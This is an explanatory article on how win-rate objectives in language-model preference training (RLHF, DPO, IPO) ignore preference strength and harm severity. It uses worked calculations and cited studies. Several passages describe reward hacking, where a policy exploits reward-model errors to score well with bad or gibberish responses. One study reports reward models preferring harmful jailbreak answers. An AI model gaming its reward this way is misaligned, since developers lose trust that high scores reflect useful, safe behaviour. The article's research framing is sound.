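# Preference strength and harm severity in win-rate objectives for language models

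## What does a win rate measure, and what does it leave out?

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a language model's answer to an alternative. Developers rank chatbots by win rate and also train models to increase it, a goal called a win-rate objective. Judges usually report only which answer they prefer, so fixing a spelling mistake and correcting a dangerous drug dose each count as one win.

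### How preference training works

A language model reads a text prompt ($x$) and produces a text response ($y$). It gives every possible response some probability and then draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. For the purposes of training, a model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Preference training shifts probability from some responses to others.

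The best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe step by step. Developers first tune a model on good example answers; this model becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They let it write two responses to each prompt and ask a person to pick the better one, which is a pairwise comparison. A choice like this is often easier and more reliable than a score on an absolute scale, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any single response a number $r(x, y)$, higher for the responses people tend to choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximize

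$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model $\pi$ is from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the trained model. The weight $\lambda$, which Rafailov and colleagues and many others write as $\beta$, sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without it, training can end in reward hacking, where the policy finds bad responses that score well. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales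 the results to sum to one. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\lambda$, its odds relative to the other are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. An explicit formula gives the best policy for a given reward, and inverting it gives the reward of a response as $\lambda \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy directly to the labelers' choices, without reinforcement learning.

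Both methods normally use ordinal feedback, which records which response is better, rather than cardinal feedback, which also records by how much. Labelers do sometimes grade the size of the difference. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale, used for early versions of the chatbot Claude, that allowed no ties and recorded how much better one response was than the other. But he notes that almost everyone reduces such grades to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

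The reduction discards information about utility, a number for how good an outcome is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 worked out formal ways to represent the strength of preferences by utilities on an interval scale. On such a scale, as with temperature in degrees Celsius, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but it still makes sense to call one difference twice as large as another.

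### The definition of a win rate

Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the preference probability, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$ given the prompt. (For a single judge, it can stand for how often that judge would choose $y$ over many repetitions.) The win rate of a model $\pi$ against a comparison source $\mu$ is the average of this probability:

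$$W(\pi; \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ P(y \succ y' \mid x) \big].$$

A win rate is the probability that a model's response to a randomly drawn prompt beats a response to the same prompt drawn from a comparison source. That source may be the reference policy, a rival chatbot or a fixed collection of answers, and a figure of 70 percent means little unless one knows which was used. A model has a win rate of exactly one half against a copy of itself, because $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1. The definition does not need a theory of why people choose as they do. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this point for a win rate against a reference policy, where it is enough that the data allow an estimate of $P$ for the responses in question.

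A response's Borda score is its average probability of beating the members of a set of alternatives. It is a win rate because one gets it by making that set, with every member equally likely, the comparison source. The name comes from an old voting rule, and it matters here because RLHF turns out to follow that rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the labelers' choices depend on something the reward model has no access to, such as who the labeler is. They proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way, on pairs drawn uniformly at random, puts responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accordingly treat RLHF without a KL limit as the Borda voting rule: the policy settles on the response with the highest score. (Once a KL penalty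 is present the sizes of the rewards matter too, and the order alone no longer settles the outcome.)

Other methods explicitly optimize a win rate. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an objective from Azar and colleagues that maximizes the average of some non-decreasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the win rate minus the penalty. Munos and colleagues also let the opponent improve, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

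*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a principled case for win rates, based on two conditions that a score must meet to respect the comparison data. For a single prompt, response and opponent, the score must rise with the preference probability $P$. Prompts, responses and opponents must also each count in proportion to how often they occur. The only scores that meet both conditions are win rates, or averages of $h(P)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. The proof assumes nothing about anybody's utilities, which is an advantage when nobody has measured them. But the label in this setting is 0 or 1, and while $h$ can stretch or compress preference probabilities, it cannot distinguish two comparisons that have the same one.

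*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units of utility. Model B is slightly better on the other two, in areas such as spelling and style, and each improvement is worth 0.2 units. If every judge picks the better response each time, Model B wins two of the three comparisons.

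| Prompt | Better response | Utility difference | Added to A's wins | Added to B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | A ahead by 33.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

B wins two thirds of the comparisons, but A is far better on average. If the judges had disagreed about a prompt, its win rates would be fractions such as 0.8 and 0.2, but never above 1. Raising the 100 to 1,000 would not change either model's win rate. The utility column does assume that improvements on different prompts can be compared on a single scale. Whitfill and Slocum get such a scale by using the utilities of one party, the model's developer, who has preferences over whole models.

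### Preference probability, preference strength and harm severity

Three quantities are easy to confuse in discussions of win rates. Preference probability is how often one response is chosen over another. Preference strength is how much better the person judging finds one response than another, expressed as a difference in utility. Harm severity is how bad a response's consequences are, regardless of the alternative.

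If two answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error, nearly everyone picks the clean one, so the preference probability is close to 1. Yet few people would mind getting the other. Whitfill and Slocum compare this with a choice between accurate health information and dangerously wrong medical advice, where the preference probability is also close to 1 but the preference is enormously stronger.

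A response that most people disprefer can also raise average utility if the minority who prefer it care much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps US high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 50 (the 80 percent is the paper's own illustration, but the utilities are invented here). Mentioning the grant has a preference probability of only 0.2, yet it raises average utility by $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$ units. A policy trained to win comparisons learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could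 itself be dangerous, so they do not conclude that strength should always count in full.

Harm severity differs from both because it belongs to a single response. Consider two answers that recommend the same lethal combination of drugs, one in slightly clearer prose. A judge forced to choose may well pick the clearer one every time. The preference probability is then high and the strength low, and both answers could kill someone. (This is also why a gap between two ratings is a poor guide when both responses are harmful.)

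Datasets that record severity therefore label each answer separately. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, sort unsafe question-and-answer pairs into three levels. Minor harm is short-lived and people recover without outside help; moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and calls for government or professional intervention; severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and takes national or international resources to repair. In a separate task, labelers state which of two answers they prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A catastrophic outcome counts as negligible on that scale if its likelihood is extremely low, so the scale measures something closer to expected harm than to severity alone.

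*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far preference and safety diverge in answers to medical questions. Clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written which, and also rated the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2. In 46.0 percent of 5,162 comparisons, the answer a clinician chose had a harmlessness rating no higher than the one the same clinician rejected. The chosen answer was strictly more harmful in only 4.0 percent of comparisons. In the other 42 percent the two ratings were equal, so something other than harmlessness must have decided the vote. Equal ratings can mean two safe answers or two unsafe ones, and the vote does not distinguish between these cases. The model clinicians preferred most received a failing rating for harmlessness (−1 or −2) 18.0 percent of the time, against 7.2 percent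 for the runner-up, but the models did not all face the same questions, so this gap is only suggestive.

### The Bradley–Terry model

RLHF and DPO both need some rule that connects choices to an underlying score, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the preference probability depends on the utility difference in a fixed way:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x,y) - u(x,y'))}}.$$

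When two responses have equal utility, a person picks each with probability one half. As the difference in utility grows, the probability moves toward 0 or 1, and the sharpness $\beta$ determines how quickly. When $\beta$ is large, a person picks the better response almost every time, even if it is only a little better. Gölz and colleagues apply the formula to each user separately, with utilities between 0 and 1, so users can have different preferences. Standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, with $\beta$ included in the scale of the rewards.

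The formula is a strong assumption because it ties preference probabilities to one another. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Zhang and Ranganath point out that, under Bradley–Terry, people must then prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. This is because the odds multiply. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 0.7 to odds of about 2.33, and their product, 3.5, corresponds to 0.778.

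In DPO the scaled log-ratio $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of $\beta$ times the utility. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The labeler's judgment determines only which response is labeled $y_w$ and which $y_l$. A labeler who found the two nearly equal contributes the same term as one who was appalled by $y_l$.

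A method built on Bradley–Terry still differs somewhat from plain win-rate maximization. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO has the same optimum as Azar and colleagues' objective with $\Psi$ set to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to a win rate but about 2.3 to the log-odds. Large utility differences could in principle affect training this way, and *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary RLHF often does pick up some preference strength from choice probabilities. It is disputed whether people's choices follow the formula closely enough to infer preference strength from them.

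## When does maximizing win rate favor a harmful response?

Maximizing win rate can favor a harmful response when a model must accept worse responses in some cases to get better ones in others. Win rate counts a small win as much as a large one, which would not matter if the model could give the best answer everywhere. In practice, training trades off one person's preferences against another's, one prompt against another, and a usually good response against a small chance of a terrible one. A KL penalty adds another trade-off, because moving away from the reference policy lowers the objective.

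### When preference strength makes no difference

If all judges rank the possible responses to a prompt in the same order, the top response beats every alternative. It therefore has the highest win rate, whatever the comparison source, and it also has the highest utility. The model should produce it whether it is better than the runner-up by 0.1 units or by 1,000. The same holds for many prompts, as long as the model can improve one answer without changing another.

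Some kinds of disagreement are harmless too. Zhang and Ranganath proved that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every objective that averages a strictly increasing function of the preference probability has the same best policy, and that policy has the highest possible win rate against every comparison source. Siththaranjan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming Bradley–Terry. They treated each judge's utility for a response as the response's average utility plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same, not too unusual, distribution for every response, a reward model fitted to the judges' choices ranks the responses by average utility. Judges may therefore disagree a great deal, as long as their utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response. This condition fails for a response that mildly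 annoys most people and helps a few enormously.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the response with the highest win rate may not have the highest average utility, even when a majority prefers the response that does to each alternative. Suppose that 51 percent of judges prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 99 percent prefer B to C. A wins both of its votes, and we can choose utilities for the judges so that A also has the highest average utility. But B has the higher Borda score, which is the average win rate against all three responses, counting a comparison with an identical copy as half a win. B scores about 0.66 and A about 0.54 because B beats the weak response C by a much larger margin. If the comparison set contained only A and B, A would have the higher score. A developer can therefore change which response maximizes win rate by adding a bad alternative to the set.

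### The break-even rule

A short calculation shows when a higher win rate goes with lower utility. Let A and B be two responses, or two models. In a randomly drawn comparison, A is better than B by $g$ units of utility with probability $p$, and worse by $L$ units otherwise. The randomness can come from the person, the prompt or the model's own sampling. If judges always choose the better response, A's win rate against B is $p$, so a win-rate objective favors A whenever $p$ exceeds one half. The expected change in utility from using A instead of B is

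$$p\,g - (1-p)\,L,$$

which is positive only when

$$\frac{L}{g} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that A wins. A response that wins 95 percent of comparisons has odds of 19 to 1, so it leaves people better off on average only if the harm when it loses is less than 19 times the benefit when it wins. With $p = 0.95$, $g = 1$ and $L = 100$, the expected change is $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$, so A leaves people worse off on average even though it wins most comparisons.

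The table gives the expected change for other values, with $g = 1$ throughout. A has the higher win rate in every row.

| A's win rate ($p$) | Break-even $L/g$ | Expected change, $L = 1$ | Expected change, $L = 10$ | Expected change, $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 | +0.10 | −3.95 | −44.45 |
| 0.80 | 4 | +0.60 | −1.20 | −19.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | +0.90 | +0.45 | −4.05 |
| 0.99 | 99 | +0.98 | +0.89 | −0.01 |
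| 0.999 | 999 | +0.998 | +0.989 | +0.899 |

When losses and gains are the same size, win rate and expected utility always agree. When a loss is 100 times as large as a gain, A has to win more than 99.01 percent of comparisons before it is worth having. (There is no limit to how negative the last column could get if $L$ kept growing, which is why Gölz and colleagues restrict utilities to the range from 0 to 1 before they calculate worst cases.)

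The rule also explains why training can remove a safety improvement. Compared with A, B is slightly worse 95 percent of the time and prevents a disaster in the remaining 5 percent. Switching from A to B would gain 4.05 units on average, but B loses 95 percent of comparisons. This calculation assumes that judges notice the harm. If some miss it and choose A, A's win rate rises above $p$, but the expected change in utility stays the same.

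Statisticians who study medical treatments have run into the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) examines choosing treatments by whether they leave patients better or worse off than the alternative would have. It compares two trials, in each of which one sixth of patients benefit from the treatment. In one trial, those patients would have died without it, so their benefit is much larger, but a count of who gains and who loses is the same for both trials. When there are only two possible outcomes, such as survival and death, counting usually does no damage, because every benefit and harm is the same size. But counting can lead to a different choice once a harm weighs more than a benefit.

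### Trade-offs between people

In the college admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, 80 percent of the students would prefer answer A, which leaves out the Pell Grant, so the break-even ratio is 4. Leaving the grant out raises average utility only if each poorer student loses less than four times what each richer student gains. The true ratio is probably far above 4, because richer students gain very little from skipping a paragraph, while missing out on a grant can decide whether a poorer student goes to college at all.

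Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a Borda score in effect converts each person's utility for a response into a percentile, the share of alternatives that the response beats for that person, and then averages these percentiles. A person's favorite answer counts for nearly 1 and their least favorite for nearly 0, however far apart their utilities are. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, differences in utility at either end hardly change the percentile, so very good and very bad outcomes get less weight than they would in an average of utilities.

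The same averaging can rank harmful answers above safe ones when labelers judge by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labelers chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input does not include which instruction a labeler had. For the test, they paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful content. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 52.4 percent of the prompts. Training only on the harmlessness comparisons cut this to 3.7 percent, but the resulting model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary questions. A model trained on both halves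 scored the harmful response higher for 25.1 percent of the prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda averaging: a harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually much more "helpful" than a refusal, and those wins count toward its score. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of utilities for each response, and scored each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range. The better of their two versions gave the harmful response the higher score for only 13.4 percent of the jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot trained on such scores might give harmful answers more or less often.

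### Trade-offs between prompts

In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt example, one model polishes two answers and the other fixes a medical error. The first model wins two thirds of the comparisons. By the break-even rule, it is the better choice only if its loss on the medical question is less than twice its gain on each of the other two, but the loss is 500 times that gain (100 units compared with 0.2).

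A model often cannot do both, because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. The KL penalty also limits how far the model can move in total. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts in a DPO training run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

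At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference policy, so every comparison has the same DPO loss, $\log 2$. A higher loss means the odds have moved toward the response the labeler rejected. Training therefore moved the model in the wrong direction on about a quarter of the comparisons while improving it on others. Whitfill and Slocum call these trade-offs arbitrary because the labels don't record which comparisons matter most, and they prove that no method limited to ordinal labels can always choose the best model. But nothing important necessarily got worse in this run. The shifts in odds may have been too small to change what the model usually writes, and the comparisons that got worse may have been trivial.

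### Trade-offs between random outputs

A model draws its response at random, so even with one person and one prompt, a change in training might make the typical response slightly better while adding a small chance of a disastrous one. The break-even rule applies here, with $p$ as the probability of drawing a good response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that an expected win rate does not distinguish a model with occasional catastrophic outputs from one that never has them. For example, two chatbots may both win 95 percent of their comparisons, even if one loses the rest because of clumsy sentences and the other because it gives dangerous advice.

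Horwitz and colleagues propose replacing the average in the objective with a risk measure, a formula from mathematical finance that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In their main version, a response's score depends most on the opponents against which it does worst. They trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with three levels of harm, and tested them against eight opponents. A response won only if a language model judged it better and a separate model scored it as less harmful. The table shows the average win rate on the worst eighth of the prompts for ordinary training and the risk-adjusted setting that did best.

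| Test prompts | Ordinary training | Best risk-adjusted setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| Helpfulness and safety conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| Low-severity harm | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Highest-severity harm | 57.2% | 60.9% |

The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Each figure comes from 100 samples and has an error of roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. On the highest-severity prompts, three of the four other risk-adjusted settings did slightly worse than ordinary training and the fourth only matched it. The method also still computes risk from preference probabilities, so a response that loses to every opponent scores 0 whether it is dull or lethal. Adjusting for risk can make a model lose less often where it is weakest, but it adds no information about how bad a loss is.

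### How far training can push a response down

A win-rate objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, and the solution puts a ceiling on how strongly training can suppress any response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the general formula. Write $w(y)$ for the win rate of response $y$ against the comparison source. The policy that maximizes average win rate minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence is

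$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Now compare two responses $y$ and $y'$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(w(y)-w(y'))/\lambda}.$$

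A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent is at most $1/\lambda$, and training can change the relative weight of two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, this limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it is reached when one response always wins and the other always loses. Relative to an average response, which wins half the time, a response that always loses falls by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

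Suppose the reference policy gives a lethal answer to a medical question 1 percent of the time. Its other answers are acceptable, and judges like them all equally well. After ideal training with $\lambda = 0.1$, the lethal answer still appears about once in 15,000 responses. If the bad answer were merely dull, and judges rejected it just as reliably, it would appear just as often.

An objective based on expected utility would treat the two differently. Utility replaces $w$ in the same formula, so a response that is worse by $L$ units is downweighted by a factor of $e^{L/\lambda}$. (Here $\lambda$ is in units of utility, so its value can't be compared with a $\lambda$ for win rates.) If utilities are bounded, this factor also has a ceiling, but only the very worst responses reach it.

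The log-odds transform is another candidate. It turns a preference probability $P$ into $\log(P/(1-P))$ before averaging, which has no upper bound. The next table compares all three objectives on invented examples. Each factor is how many times rarer ideal training makes the response relative to an ordinary one, with ordinary responses as the comparison source. I use $\lambda = 0.1$ for win rate and log-odds and $\lambda = 10$ for expected utility.

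| Response | Chance of beating an ordinary response | Utility lost | Factor, win rate | Factor, log-odds | Factor, expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spelling mistake | 0.001 | 1 | 147 | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 |
| Obvious lethal error | 0.001 | 100 | 147 | $10^{30}$ | 22,000 |
| Lethal error that a fifth of judges miss | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 1 million | 22,000 |

Log-odds gives enormous factors, but their size depends on how certain the judges are. The spelling mistake and the obvious lethal error receive the same penalty, and the lethal error that some judges miss receives a smaller one. This could not happen if people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, because the log-odds would be proportional to the difference in utility, and losses of 1 unit and 100 units would lead to different preference probabilities. The problem arises when almost everyone can see which response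 is better but hardly anyone cares about the difference.

### Why researchers limit the objective on purpose

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues deliberately chose plain win rate, with its ceiling, over log-odds because log-odds gives too much weight in training to preferences that look certain. Under log-odds, a rise in preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as one from 0.5 to 0.91. If one response always beats another, the log-odds is infinite. The best policy then never produces the losing response, and the KL penalty can't prevent this, however large $\lambda$ is.

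Preference data often makes preferences look more certain than they are. If 80 percent of people prefer a response and a developer asks three of them, all three will prefer it about half the time, and the estimated preference probability will be 1. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which always makes the preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, in which response $a$ beat both of the others. DPO learned to produce $a$ every time, at every penalty strength they tried. With their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), the policy stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

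IPO maximizes win rate minus a KL penalty, and the cap appears directly in its training loss. For each pair in the data, the loss is smallest when the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by exactly $1/(2\lambda)$ compared with the reference policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this target is 5, which gives the same $e^5$ as before. The target stops one labeler's choice from pushing the model further, which is sensible if the labeler may have been careless. But it is the same however harmful the rejected response is, even if that response would have killed someone.

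Standard RLHF suffers less from overfitting than DPO, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because developers regularize the separate reward model and its rewards never get close to infinity. But the reward model makes mistakes, and training exploits them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model, even with the KL penalty. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

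A bounded objective limits the effect of such errors by the same arithmetic that keeps it from strongly suppressing the lethal answer. Suppose the reference policy writes a piece of gibberish once in a million responses, and a faulty reward model gives it a score of 1,000 when ordinary answers score around 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the raw score as the reward, the best policy writes almost nothing but gibberish. If the reward is a win rate, the faulty model can at most count the gibberish as winning every comparison. Its probability then rises by a factor of at most about 148, to roughly one in 6,700.

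Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a bounded reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their reward is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for the new response and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for a response from the reference policy. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the probability that the new response beats the reference response. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had another language model compare its responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the trained model's length-corrected win rate was 0.1 percent with the raw score as the reward and 70.8 percent with the bounded reward.

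Simply cutting off extreme scores did not help. When Fu and colleagues clipped the score to within one standard deviation of its running average, the win rate was 0. They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Training on the raw score eventually collapsed on three of the four base models, while training on the bounded reward did not collapse on any of them, and on Qwen3-4B both versions remained stable. They say the bounded reward does little to improve the best model found during a run, and mainly lets training continue longer without collapsing.

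Fu and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with $\lambda = 0.005$. The probability of a response that always loses could therefore fall by a factor of $e^{100}$ relative to that of an average one, so the ceiling hardly matters and a lethal answer would almost never appear under ideal training. The model is protected here because the reward flattens out at the top, but the reward also flattens out at the bottom. A response that scores 10 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.00005, and one that scores 100 points below gets practically 0. If the reward model had learned that the second response was far more dangerous, the bounded reward would lose nearly all of that information. Fu and colleagues measured success by win rates and general quality scores, which a rare severe harm would hardly change.

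The choice of formula may also matter less in practice than it seems. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 72 settings, covering every combination of three transforms (plain win rate, a logarithm and log-odds), four penalty strengths, two datasets and three ways of estimating preferences. None of the transforms was consistently best. How well the optimizer reduced its training loss predicted the final win rate better than the transform or the penalty strength did. The exact solutions describe the result of fully optimizing the objective, and real training runs often fall well short of that.

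Bounding the objective limits the influence of every extreme signal, including the correct ones. This helps if most extreme signals are labeling accidents or reward-model errors, but it is harmful if some of them reflect real disasters. A developer can raise this limit by lowering $\lambda$, but that also strengthens the effect of every other preference. To bring the lethal answer from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a billion, $\lambda$ would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.03. A response that loses to ordinary ones by only 60 to 40 would then become about 25 times rarer relative to them, instead of 2.7 times rarer. Suppressing the lethal answer this way would therefore also suppress many harmless answers that people only slightly disprefer.

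## Can preference strength be recovered from comparisons alone?

Many comparisons together can reveal preference strength, though a single comparison cannot, because people choose less consistently when two options are close in value. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the share of choices for the better response determines the utility difference, apart from the unit of measurement. In practice, recovering preference strength depends on whether real choices fit the model and whether there are enough of them to estimate the shares.

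### How inconsistent choices reveal strength

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the utility difference gives

$$\beta\,\big(u(x,y) - u(x,y')\big) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y' \mid x)}.$$

Suppose judges prefer a concise answer to a rambling one 60 percent of the time, and a correct drug dose to a wrong one 98 percent of the time. The log-odds are $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and $\log 49 \approx 3.89$. The unknown sharpness $\beta$ cancels in their ratio, so the preference for the correct dose is about 9.6 times as strong. A plain win rate understates this difference. Giving the better answer instead of the worse one raises the chance of winning by 0.96 for the drug dose and 0.20 for concision, a ratio of only 4.8.

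There is good evidence that people choose more consistently as the difference between the options grows. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. In early experiments, people judging which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger. Dashiell found the same pattern for color preferences in 1937, and Mosteller and Nogee found it for gambles in 1951.

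A perfectly consistent judge reveals less about preference strength than an inconsistent one. If a judge always picks the better response, every preference probability is 0 or 1, and the log-odds are infinite whether the difference between the responses is large or small. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which has the Bradley–Terry form, reveal cardinal information about the reward, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order.

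*ResponseRank* argues that ordinary reward models learn some of this information. If judges choose a response with probability $p$ and the reward model predicts $q$, the average training loss is $-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest when $q = p$. To minimize its loss, a reward model must therefore learn reward differences of the right size. It doesn't need repeated judgments of the same pair, because a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar scores. For example, suppose 1,000 different pairs each contain one concise and one rambling answer, and each pair is judged once. If 600 of the labels favor the concise answer and the network treats the pairs alike, it minimizes its loss by predicting 0.6, which means a reward difference of 0.41. In simulations with known utilities, the reward differences of Bradley–Terry models correlated with the sizes of the true differences,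 although models that also received simulated response times did better.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers with unlimited data. If some set of scores can reproduce the true preference probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, training finds those probabilities. Otherwise, it finds the closest probabilities the formula allows, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

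A good fit still does not prove that the scores are utilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that the data fit Bradley–Terry perfectly whenever each prompt's preferred answer comes from one source, such as a strong model, and its rejected answer comes independently from another, such as a weak model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer could build such a dataset without asking anyone to judge the answers, so the scores need not measure how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another.

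### When nearly everyone agrees

Whitfill and Slocum's two examples from earlier, an obvious spelling mistake and dangerously wrong medical advice, both lose nearly every comparison. Bradley–Terry can in principle still distinguish them, since a preference probability of 0.9999 has higher log-odds than one of 0.999, but nobody could check the resulting predictions. Suppose the spelling mistake lowers utility by 1 unit and loses 999 comparisons out of 1,000, so its log-odds of losing are about 6.9. If the medical advice lowers utility by 100 units, its log-odds of losing should be about 690, and judges should prefer it about once in $10^{300}$ comparisons. People click the wrong button much more often than that. When most dissenting votes are accidents, every obvious difference has about the same preference probability, however much is at stake.

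People also agree more when options are easy to compare. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. Two answers that differ only by one typo are very similar, so almost everyone can tell which is better. Long treatment plans are harder to compare because they may differ in dozens of ways, some of which favor the worse plan.

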